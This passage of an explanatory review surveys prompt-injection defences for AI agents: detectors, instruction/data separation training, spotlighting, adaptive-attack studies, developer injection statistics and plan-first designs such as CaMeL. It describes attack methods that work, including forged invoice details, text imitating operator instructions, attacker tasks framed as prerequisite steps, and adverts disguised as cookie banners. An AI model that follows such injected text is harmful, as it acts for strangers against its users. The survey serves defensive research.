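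DataSentinel did much worse when the attacker's task was of the same type as the user's. In one test, the user wanted to know whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker wanted to change the answer. DataSentinel missed 87% of the attacks optimised against it. The attacker needed only misleading content, not an unrelated instruction that would distract the detecting model. A forged account number works the same way, because both the user and the thief want the agent to pay an invoice.

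*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose model, without additional training, to check whether a text contains an injection. If the model finds one, it quotes the passage, and software deletes that passage before the agent continues. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the guard, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean texts. It reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent from 55% to zero. DataSentinel missed 49% of injections on the same benchmark.

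The undefended agent also ran on GPT-4.1, so the same model could recognise injections that it would otherwise have obeyed. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that some models identified an injection in a web page when asked to look for one but followed it when carrying out a task. A separate screening step can therefore help even if it uses the same model as the agent.

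### False alarms

Detectors that do well on one benchmark often fail on another. Liu ran 15 detectors on the clean tool replies from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and then on versions of those replies with planted injections. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers. The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold, and the others use a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on that benchmark.

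| Detector | Clean AgentDojo replies flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
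| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's training data explains its BIPIA score. The data included 1,116 BIPIA examples, and the test placed different attacks in the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard was also trained on most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of tool replies. It caught 52% of these attacks and 56% of the ones absent from its training data, so training on the wording gave it no advantage. Horizon-Labs's training data did not overlap with the benchmarks, but it did include injections inside documents and tool replies.

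In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard gave its maximum score to the harmless message confirming the new password, which would have stopped the task before the agent paid the bill. A firm that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA result would see many such failures. If BIPIA is a fair guide to injections in emailed invoices, a firm that instead chose Horizon-Labs for its results on tool replies might miss most of them.

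Because injections are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms for each real injection. Chen and colleagues collected 1.09 million distinct pages that a working browser agent had read and that a detector or a search for suspicious phrases had flagged. Three strong models then examined each page twice, and only 5.3% of the pages got the four votes out of six needed to count as containing a real injection.

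The researchers used the confirmed injections to build a benchmark in which each attacked page has an otherwise identical clean copy. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models, wrongly flagged 14–15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4–5%, but missed about one injection in five. A much smaller model, trained on pairs of attacked and clean pages, wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 7.4% of the clean pages, depending on page format.

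At a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, a million clean pages would set off 14,000 alarms. Khodayari and colleagues found about eight injections per million pages in their web archive. Their count is a minimum, and the benchmark's clean pages are probably harder to classify than ordinary ones, but false alarms would still far outnumber real attacks. Users who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

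### Attackers who test their text first

All of Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, so a determined attacker would do better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) let an automated attacker revise its text using each detector's score. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against agents protected by ProtectAI, Prompt Guard or Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. A different automated attack bypassed DataSentinel in every case. In a contest, more than 500 people found hundreds of ways past the detectors. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

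PromptArmor was not among the defences in that study. Shi and colleagues tested it with their own adaptive attacker, a program that repeatedly rewrites attack templates, and the attacker succeeded in only 0.34% of cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also shown attack success rates near zero in their developers' tests. Qu and colleagues give PromptArmor only partial credit because nothing guarantees that the guard model will find every injection.

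Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked harmless and contained no obvious attempt to override the user. A stricter threshold might have caught them, but it would also have blocked more legitimate messages. Invoices present the same difficulty, because genuine suppliers also write to say their bank details have changed.

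## Whether a model can tell instructions from data

An injection that gets past every detector enters the agent's context, where the model has to treat it as data. Researchers call this ability instruction and data separation. A model that has it follows instructions in one part of its input and does not follow any that appear in another part. This ability is a property of the model, independent of any filters or checks around it.

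### Measuring separation

Egor Zverev and colleagues defined the property formally in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They then add a probe *x*, an instruction that has nothing to do with the task, and run the model twice, once with the probe in the data and once with the probe in the instruction. The separation score is the average, over many such cases, of

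*D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

where *D* measures how far apart the two outputs are, as probability distributions over possible replies. A score of zero means that the model responds to the probe in the same way wherever it appears.

This version is hard to use because many commercial models don't provide access to their probabilities and because two outputs can differ for reasons unrelated to the probe. The practical test therefore gives each probe a "witness", a word that should appear in the reply only if the model carried out the probe. For example, if the task is to summarise an article about bees and the probe asks for the capital of France, the witness is "Paris". The practical score is calculated only from probes that the model carried out when they were in the instruction, and is the share of these that it did not carry out when they were in the data. If a model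 carries out 90 of 100 probes in the instruction and 27 of those 90 in the data, it scores 63 out of 90, or 70%.

The test set has 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. *ASIDE* (2025), a later paper that uses the same test, also reports how often a model follows the instructions it should. Without this second figure, a model that rarely followed any instruction could appear to separate instructions from data well, based on only a few probes.

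None of the models that Zverev and colleagues originally tested separated instructions from data well. Rewording the prompt and further training either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now old, but the paper's definition of this separation is still the clearest available.

### A recipe the user asked the agent to follow

The probes are easy to score because they are clearly unrelated to the user's task, such as a question about the capital of France in an article about bees that the user wants summarised. A harder case is a user asking a cooking assistant to follow an online recipe. The oven temperature is an instruction that arrives as data, but the user wants the assistant to act on it, so a model that ignored every instruction in its data would fail at the task.

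The definition can still hold here if the assistant is obeying only the user, who said to follow the recipe, and the recipe supplies a temperature as an invoice supplies an amount. But if the recipe also tells the reader to buy a particular pan, we can't tell from that sentence's position in the model's input whether the user's request covers it. The test has no probes of this kind, so a model that would buy the pan could still score 100%.

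Separation also doesn't protect against a forged account number, which isn't an instruction. The definition assumes the boundary between instruction and data is already set, so if the host software puts a stranger's words on the instruction side, a model that obeys them counts as correct.

A high score is therefore good evidence about one kind of attack, in which a command unrelated to the user's task sits in text the software has correctly identified as data. Such attacks are common, though, and developers have tried several ways to stop them inside the model.

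### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, needs no change to the model. The host software alters untrusted text before the model reads it. In the standing instructions, the operator explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything in text altered this way.

The simplest version, delimiting, puts a marker before and after the text. An attacker who guesses the marker can fake the end of the passage and continue as if speaking for the operator. Datamarking avoids this by replacing the spaces between words with an unusual character throughout the passage. The strongest version converts the text into a code such as Base64, which represents any data using 64 ordinary characters. The model has to decode the passage as it reads, and an injected command no longer resembles anything a user would type. In 2024, only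 the most capable models could decode the text without making mistakes in the task.

Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it, cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2%. But this rule is only another instruction in the context, and no software enforces it. An attacker can still succeed by writing text that the model follows instead of the rule.

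Prompt sandwiching has the same weakness. The host software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the real task last.

### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained a model to follow an instruction hierarchy. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's, and text from tools ranks lowest. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

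One kind of training example taught the model to follow harmless lower-ranked instructions. The researchers split up a compound request, such as one for a short poem in Spanish. The operator might ask for a short poem and the user for Spanish, and the right answer was still a short poem in Spanish. The other kind taught the model to resist conflicting instructions by training it to answer as if it had never seen them.

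For text from tools, the researchers simplified the problem by counting every instruction as a conflict and training the model to ignore it. That is safe for emails that order a second payment, but it gives the wrong answer for the oven temperature.

StruQ, short for structured queries, came from a group at Berkeley in the same year and has two parts. The first is ordinary software that assembles each query from an instruction and some data, marks where each begins with reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that imitates those tokens, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. The second is a model trained on queries in this format, some with an extra instruction planted in the data. The correct response in training always answered the real instruction and ignored the planted one.

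SecAlign, from an overlapping group, used the same kind of query but gave the model a bad response to learn from as well as a good one. For a query *x* containing an injection, the good response *y₊* answers the user and the bad response *y₋* answers the attacker. Training increases the quantity

log [ π(*y₊*|*x*) / π₀(*y₊*|*x*) ] − log [ π(*y₋*|*x*) / π₀(*y₋*|*x*) ]

where π is the probability that the model gives a response and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. The quantity grows when the good response becomes more likely, and also when the bad response becomes less likely. StruQ's training pushes only on the first. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because the researchers planted the injections and know which answer belongs to whom. Meta SecAlign, released in July 2025, is a large open model trained in this way.

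### Giving data its own representation

Reserved tokens mark only the edges of a passage, so in the middle of a long email, the model has to infer from distant markers whether a sentence belongs to the instructions or the data. *ASIDE* instead changes the representation of every token.

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers stored in a table. Normally the word "pay" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged but rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, and it preserves all the relationships among data tokens. The first layer of the network can then distinguish the two uses of "pay" without using any other word.

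The model still needs training to use the difference. ASIDE trained models on ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no attacks among them, and found that the models separated instructions from data better without becoming less useful. The models were also harder to attack with standard injections. This is encouraging because the improvement can't come from memorising attacks. The rotation labels the two kinds of token very clearly, but it doesn't stop the later layers of the network from combining them in any way learned in training.

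### AgentDojo and attackers who adapt

Most of these methods were first tried on single questions with a passage of text attached. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, tests agents that use tools in a simulated office suite, Slack workspace, bank and travel service. The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs each task with every goal in the same setting, for a total of 629 combinations. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file that also contains an attacker's instructions to send money elsewhere.

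A program then inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved. It reports how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Task completion without an attack is measured because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing. The program can't detect a biased assessment that leaves the accounts unchanged.

AgentDojo comes with a set of ready-made attacks, and many developers reported results against only those. The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used on detectors in October 2025 also broke spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. The study covered twelve defences, two of which aim only to stop users from misusing a model. In each round, its automated attacks generated new texts, tried them on the defended system and used those that came closest to working to guide the next round. In one version,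 a language model rewrote the best texts so far. In another, the attacking model's weights changed as it learned what worked.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (AgentDojo) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching (AgentDojo) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign (AgentDojo) | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ (its developers' own test) | – | every case tried |

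Many of the successful attacks on StruQ imitated messages from the operator. StruQ's software removes forged boundary tokens, but these attacks worked without them, using ordinary sentences that sounded like standing instructions. The software secures the boundary between instructions and data, but the model's tendency to ignore instructions in the data is only learned, and can fail. On AgentDojo, one successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

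In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, human attackers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. As a group, they succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

The attackers in the study could use a great deal of computing power and see how the defended system responded to each attempt, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken but didn't measure how much effort that took, so a defence that fails in their study may still stop a careless attacker. The version of spotlighting they describe uses delimiters, so they didn't test the encoded version, and ASIDE wasn't among the twelve defences they tested.

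They also point out that image-recognition researchers went through the same cycle a decade earlier. Training on a stock of old attacks failed there too, but generating new attacks against the model during training worked, at least partly.

### What developers measured in 2026

The large developers now routinely train their models on attacks. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Anthropic rewards Claude for recognising an injection and refusing to comply, even if the text sounds urgent or authoritative. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. Both companies publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model.

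The most detailed figures are those Anthropic published in 2026 for Claude Opus 5. The table shows the model's results with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it acts. Each scenario is a separate task with its own injection, and the attacker gets several attempts at each.

| Surface | Scenarios and attempts at each | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
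|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Browser | 129 × 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

"Computer use" means the agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In the first two rows, the safeguards are probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. In the browser, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Only the columns without safeguards measure the model's own ability to tell instructions from data. The other columns measure the whole product, which is what matters to a customer.

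Attack success rates are much lower when counted per attempt than per scenario. Fewer than one attempt in 150 succeeded against the coding agent, but a persistent attacker succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The per-scenario rate is more relevant to a company worried about a single determined attacker.

The attacks also differ in strength between rows. The computer-use attacker practised on the test scenarios. The coding attacker did too, but against earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic argues that real attackers don't know the exact deployment and risk being noticed if they keep trying. This argument applies less to a product that anyone can buy and test at home.

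The zero in the browser row is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out rare failures. If they were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the share of situations where an attack can succeed could be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

Newer or more capable models are not always more robust. Without safeguards and with extended thinking, 29.7% of browser injection attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. On a different benchmark, which used fixed attacks and other surfaces, Mythos 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for giving Mythos 5's weaker resistance to injections little prominence under a reassuring headline. Figures for Opus 5 are therefore a poor guide to later models, such as those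 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's results show how much a model's measured resistance depends on the choice of attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three versions. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Luna slightly the safest by this measure. The order was reversed in Anthropic's results for the same three versions on the benchmark with fixed attacks, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

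### One attempt and fifteen

The security company Gray Swan developed that benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection, with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. Contestants wrote attacks for 28 scenarios, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked on many models. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and other companies' models in their public versions, which may include safeguards.

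For Claude Opus 5, the chance of a successful attack was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If every attempt were an independent draw with the same chance of success, the chance that all 15 fail would be 0.998¹⁵, and the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 0.030, or 3.0%.

The measured figure is a third lower, and rounding doesn't explain the gap. A reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give between 2.2% and 3.7% over 15 attempts.

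The most likely explanation is that successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. If 27 of the 28 scenarios were immune and all the successes came from one, the chance of success in that scenario would be 28 × 0.2%, or 5.6%, per attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 58%. Averaged over all 28 scenarios, that 58% becomes 2.1%, very close to the reported figure. Repeated attempts add less than the simple formula predicts because many of them are made on scenarios where an attack has already succeeded or never will.

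Anthropic's computer-use test shows this pattern. About 15 of 2,800 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The pattern is more extreme in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when that model operated a screen with extended thinking and no safeguards. If attacks succeeded independently at that rate, at least one would almost certainly succeed well before the 200th attempt. The measured figure at 200 attempts was 78.6%, which is what would result if at least one attack succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios.

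The two percentages for Opus 5 don't show where the successes cluster. A few scenarios may be weak, or a few of the 1,130 attacks may be strong, and each case would need a different remedy. The gap between the percentages also doesn't mean that the model grows more suspicious as failed attempts pile up, since clustering produces the same figures without any learning.

A real attacker could also do better than 2.0% in 15 tries, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed before Anthropic ran them on Opus 5. An attacker who revises the text after each failure makes later attempts more likely to work.

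If an attacker doesn't care who the victims are, clustering doesn't change the total number of successful attacks. If 10,000 agents each read one attack and the average success rate is 0.2%, about 20 will follow the attacker's instructions, whether the successes are spread evenly or all fall on the same kind of task.

### Text the user pastes in

All of these tests put the hostile text in a tool result, where the host software can identify it as data. But people also paste emails and web pages into their own messages. The software then labels the pasted text as the user's, and every method that depends on the label fails. StruQ puts a pasted email in the instruction part, ASIDE leaves the email's embeddings unrotated, and the instruction hierarchy gives it the user's rank.

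Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Anthropic also says it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says the weakness is in text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the handling of pasted text as one of the behaviours that differ from Opus 5.

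A model could become better at separation, as Zverev and colleagues define it, and worse at telling a user's own instructions from text the user has pasted. The more reliably it obeys whatever is in the user's part of the input, the more reliably it will obey an email pasted there. Applications can help by providing a separate place for quoted material, so that the software can label it as data. But someone who pastes in a letter from their landlord and types "please deal with this" may well want the agent to do what the letter asks.

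## Fixing the agent's steps before it reads untrusted content

No model ignores injected commands every time, so some designs don't rely on the model to do so. The agent chooses its steps from the user's request alone, before it opens a stranger's email. The email can then supply only values for those steps, such as an amount or an account number.

Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a guarantee that the planner alone determines which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. A fixed plan provides this guarantee but not what the paper calls data-flow security, which keeps untrusted content from manipulating the values those functions use.

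### A planner that never reads the email

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides the agent into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes work between them and stores the results.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1, then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model has seen only the names of the variables. A hidden command in the email can spoil the summary, but it never reaches a model with tools.

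Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its reply is one of them and then pass the reply to the privileged model.

He also called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake could leak untrusted text to the privileged model. A corrupted summary could still persuade the user to copy private data into a stranger's website. Hostile text that the user pastes in still counts as the user's own.

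### CaMeL and the invoice

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind described another weakness. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had missed it. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the agent then sends the document to that address.

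The researchers' system, CaMeL, adds checks on the values. It works in four stages:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it in a format that the program specifies, such as an email address.
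4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from, and checks each tool call against a policy before running it.

For the invoice, the privileged model might write this:

```
email = find_email("invoice from supplier")
bill  = quarantined_model("Extract the total and account", email)
order = find_order("supplier")
if bill.total == order.total:
    pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.total)
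```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden command to make a second payment and send the firm's price list to a competitor. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return a total and an account number. The program makes one payment and sends no email, and nothing in the invoice can add a step to the program.

A false claim about an agreed surcharge fails as well, because the program only compares the invoice total with the order total. Even if the claim causes the quarantined model to report a lower total that matches the order, the program pays only that lower total. But this protection depends on how the privileged model wrote the program. If the program had used the quarantined model to judge whether the invoice matched the order, the supplier could have influenced the answer and received the full amount.

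The quarantined model copies the forged account number correctly, and unless a policy prevents it, the program pays the thief. The interpreter records that the number came from an email, so a policy could block payment to any account that isn't in the firm's register, or require the user to approve the payment.

A policy protects only what it covers. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of AgentDojo's payment tool, where injected text could raise the amount of a payment despite CaMeL's policy for the tool.

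Policies also block legitimate work. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's simulated bank. This is probably because a strict policy can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. CaMeL's developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. They acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies, and may start accepting every approval request if they see too many.

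Because CaMeL's planner writes the program before seeing any data, it also has to know the structure of each tool's output in advance, which an ordinary agent can work out by looking at the output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the agents could complete a reasonable share of tasks only when the tool descriptions gave full details of what each tool returns. The researchers consider adding these details a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

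### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They therefore ask what useful work a restricted agent can do. Their rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns, including Willison's two-model design and CaMeL's program-based design.

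| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees the results | Any task where the next step depends on a result | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Changing course because of what it reads | Alter what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
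| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a second step combines the answers | Interpreting one document in the light of another | Get their own document misclassified |
| Dual model | A planner with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Planning around what the text contains | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs | Responding to anything the program doesn't anticipate | Corrupt values, as in the dual-model pattern |
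| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context once the model has acted on it | Tailoring the reply to the request's wording | Influence the first action |

In one of their examples of map-reduce, a user wants an agent to find this month's invoices among the user's files and email them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At most, a malicious file can then get itself labelled an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by planting a real one. A second model writes and sends the email. This protects the user only if the second model attaches the files without reading them. Otherwise, a command in any of them could reach a model that has an email tool.

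Context minimisation is the only one of the six that addresses hostile text in the user's own message. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a chatbot for the price of a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query, and the software then deletes the message, including the discount instruction, before the model writes its reply. This works for a price enquiry, but not when the agent needs to keep a long pasted letter in order to act on it.

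### Letting only numbers and fixed choices through

Many tasks are impossible if the planner sees nothing of what the quarantined model reads. For example, a programming agent can't fix a bug without knowing what the bug report describes. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extend Willison's exception for fixed categories. Their quarantined model can send the planner whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer has vetted, but not free text. It can combine values only in short lists, because a long list of numbers could encode a sentence.

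The researchers built three agents this way. The first shops online. The quarantined model gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for relevance and one for how strongly it supports the product, and the planner sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. The second arranges meetings by email, and its planner receives the other person's suggested times as choices from a fixed list of slots.

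The third agent fixes software bugs. The quarantined model reads the bug report, picks a bug type from a list, and identifies suspicious code by file number and line number. Another model uses this information to draft three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has read the report chooses among the plans by returning a number, and a final model writes the fix without seeing the report.

| Agent (model) | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
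|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meetings (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attacks were fixed texts, one for each agent, which alone would be a weak test. The design is stronger evidence because it leaves no way for a written command to reach the planner. The shopping and scheduling agents lost no performance because a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything the planner needs. The bug-fixing agent made about a third fewer successful repairs, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of the natural-language explanation in a bug report.

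A forged account number is still a whole number, so it passes straight to the planner. An attacker can't use a bug report to instruct the agent to create a back door, but could use one to direct the agent to a working security check and label it as faulty logic. Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent often can't know its steps until it has read something. If a user asks it to "Read my emails and complete all the action items", the emails contain the plan. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* gives the example of software repair, where each fix changes what fails next.

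Estimates of how common such tasks are depend on the benchmark. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) classified the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. They judged that an ordinary program written in advance could do 81% of them. The other 19% also needed a quarantined model, for example to tell whether a review was negative, but no task needed a new plan partway through.

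Piet and colleagues labelled the tasks by hand and didn't run an agent on them. They also assumed that every website offers a complete and trustworthy set of functions for software to call, but few websites do. For instance, the forum's own functions are enough for only a third of its tasks.

AgentDojo also favours fixed plans. *Trident* (2026) reports that only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks depend on data that the agent reads. The same researchers built ReplanInject, a benchmark in which part of the plan depends on untrusted content in 43 of 45 tasks. None of these benchmarks is a sample of real requests, so the proportion that a fixed plan could handle is still unknown.

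### Writing every branch beforehand

One reply is to plan for everything that might happen. Foerster and colleagues tried this with computer-use agents, where fixed plans seem least suitable. Their version of CaMeL writes a full set of alternative branches before it sees the screen. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, and a second call checks the description against a prediction, such as that a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter then takes the matching branch.

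These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan never ran. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the defended agent completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The 57% is useful only if someone can pick out the successful attempt. Retrying is also easier in a benchmark, which resets the computer each time, than in real use, where an agent may be unable to undo a payment to the wrong account.

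The paper's headline also includes a 19% improvement for a small open model, which comes from giving the defended agent three attempts. On its first attempt, the defended agent completed 51 of 339 tasks, compared with about 60 for the undefended agent.

Every extra branch also gives an attacker another path to choose. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they disguised an advert as a cookie banner. The plan already included a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site without leaving its plan. They tested two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first model's findings. The comparison stopped the attack with simple banners but failed with more elaborate ones. Small changes to an advert's pixels defeated both.

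*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) concludes that such agents also need a guarantee that the outcome will stay within what the user authorised, even when untrusted data determines which branch the agent takes. Its proposed system checks the type, address and contents of each web request against the agent's current branch.

### Replanning without reading the page

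Another response is to let the planner try again but limit the information it receives about the failure. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent called Baya that writes and tests a whole program before contacting a website. If the program fails, Baya receives an error message, such as one saying that a required quantity was missing, and can rewrite the program up to three times. The message must not contain anything from the site's pages, because even a product name or username could contain an injection.

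Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. An ordinary agent with the same website functions completed 66.7%, and one that used only a browser completed 55.1%. On the WASP benchmark, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% succeeded against the agent with website functions and 25.5% against the browser-only agent. Baya was much slower, taking 327 seconds per task compared with 87 and 60 for the other two.

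The researchers had to prepare each website's functions by hand, filling gaps and documenting rules that the site's own descriptions omitted. Baya's results therefore show what is possible on sites prepared this way. They don't cover attacks that stay within the program, such as getting the agent to buy a counterfeit.

An agent that replans only after an error will miss mistakes that don't produce one. *Kaer* (2026) describes a multi-agent system whose planner learns of failures only through fixed templates. In a task about customer complaints, the first plan left out some necessary sources. Every subtask reported success, so the planner never revised the plan. An ordinary agent might have noticed the gap by reading the results.

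*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the plan to a single action. Suppose a shopkeeper asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. Software covers the review and any adverts on the screen with labelled placeholders. The planner receives this masked screen and writes a small program for the next action, which is to get the review's text and type it into Description. A separate model reads the review, and another locates the field on the masked screen. If the review contains an instruction to use the Title field instead, the agent types that instruction into Description with the rest of the review.

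Masking the screen while locating the field matters because a fixed program can still click in the wrong place. When Choudhary and colleagues attacked Foerster and colleagues' agent with misleading content, in four runs out of five it clicked the downvote button on another post instead of the upvote button it was looking for.

Across 6,000 runs on WebArena tasks with three recent models, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for Foerster and colleagues' design. The gap between the two secure designs may be partly due to the models, because the older design used GPT-5 for all its planning. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the undefended agent. The researchers didn't test it against attacks. They argue that its design makes it secure, assuming that the masks cover everything an attacker can write. They wrote the masking rules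 by hand for each site.

The agent in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) also plans from a masked screen, but it can unmask an element. Its user lists trusted websites and email contacts beforehand.

### Planning around approvals

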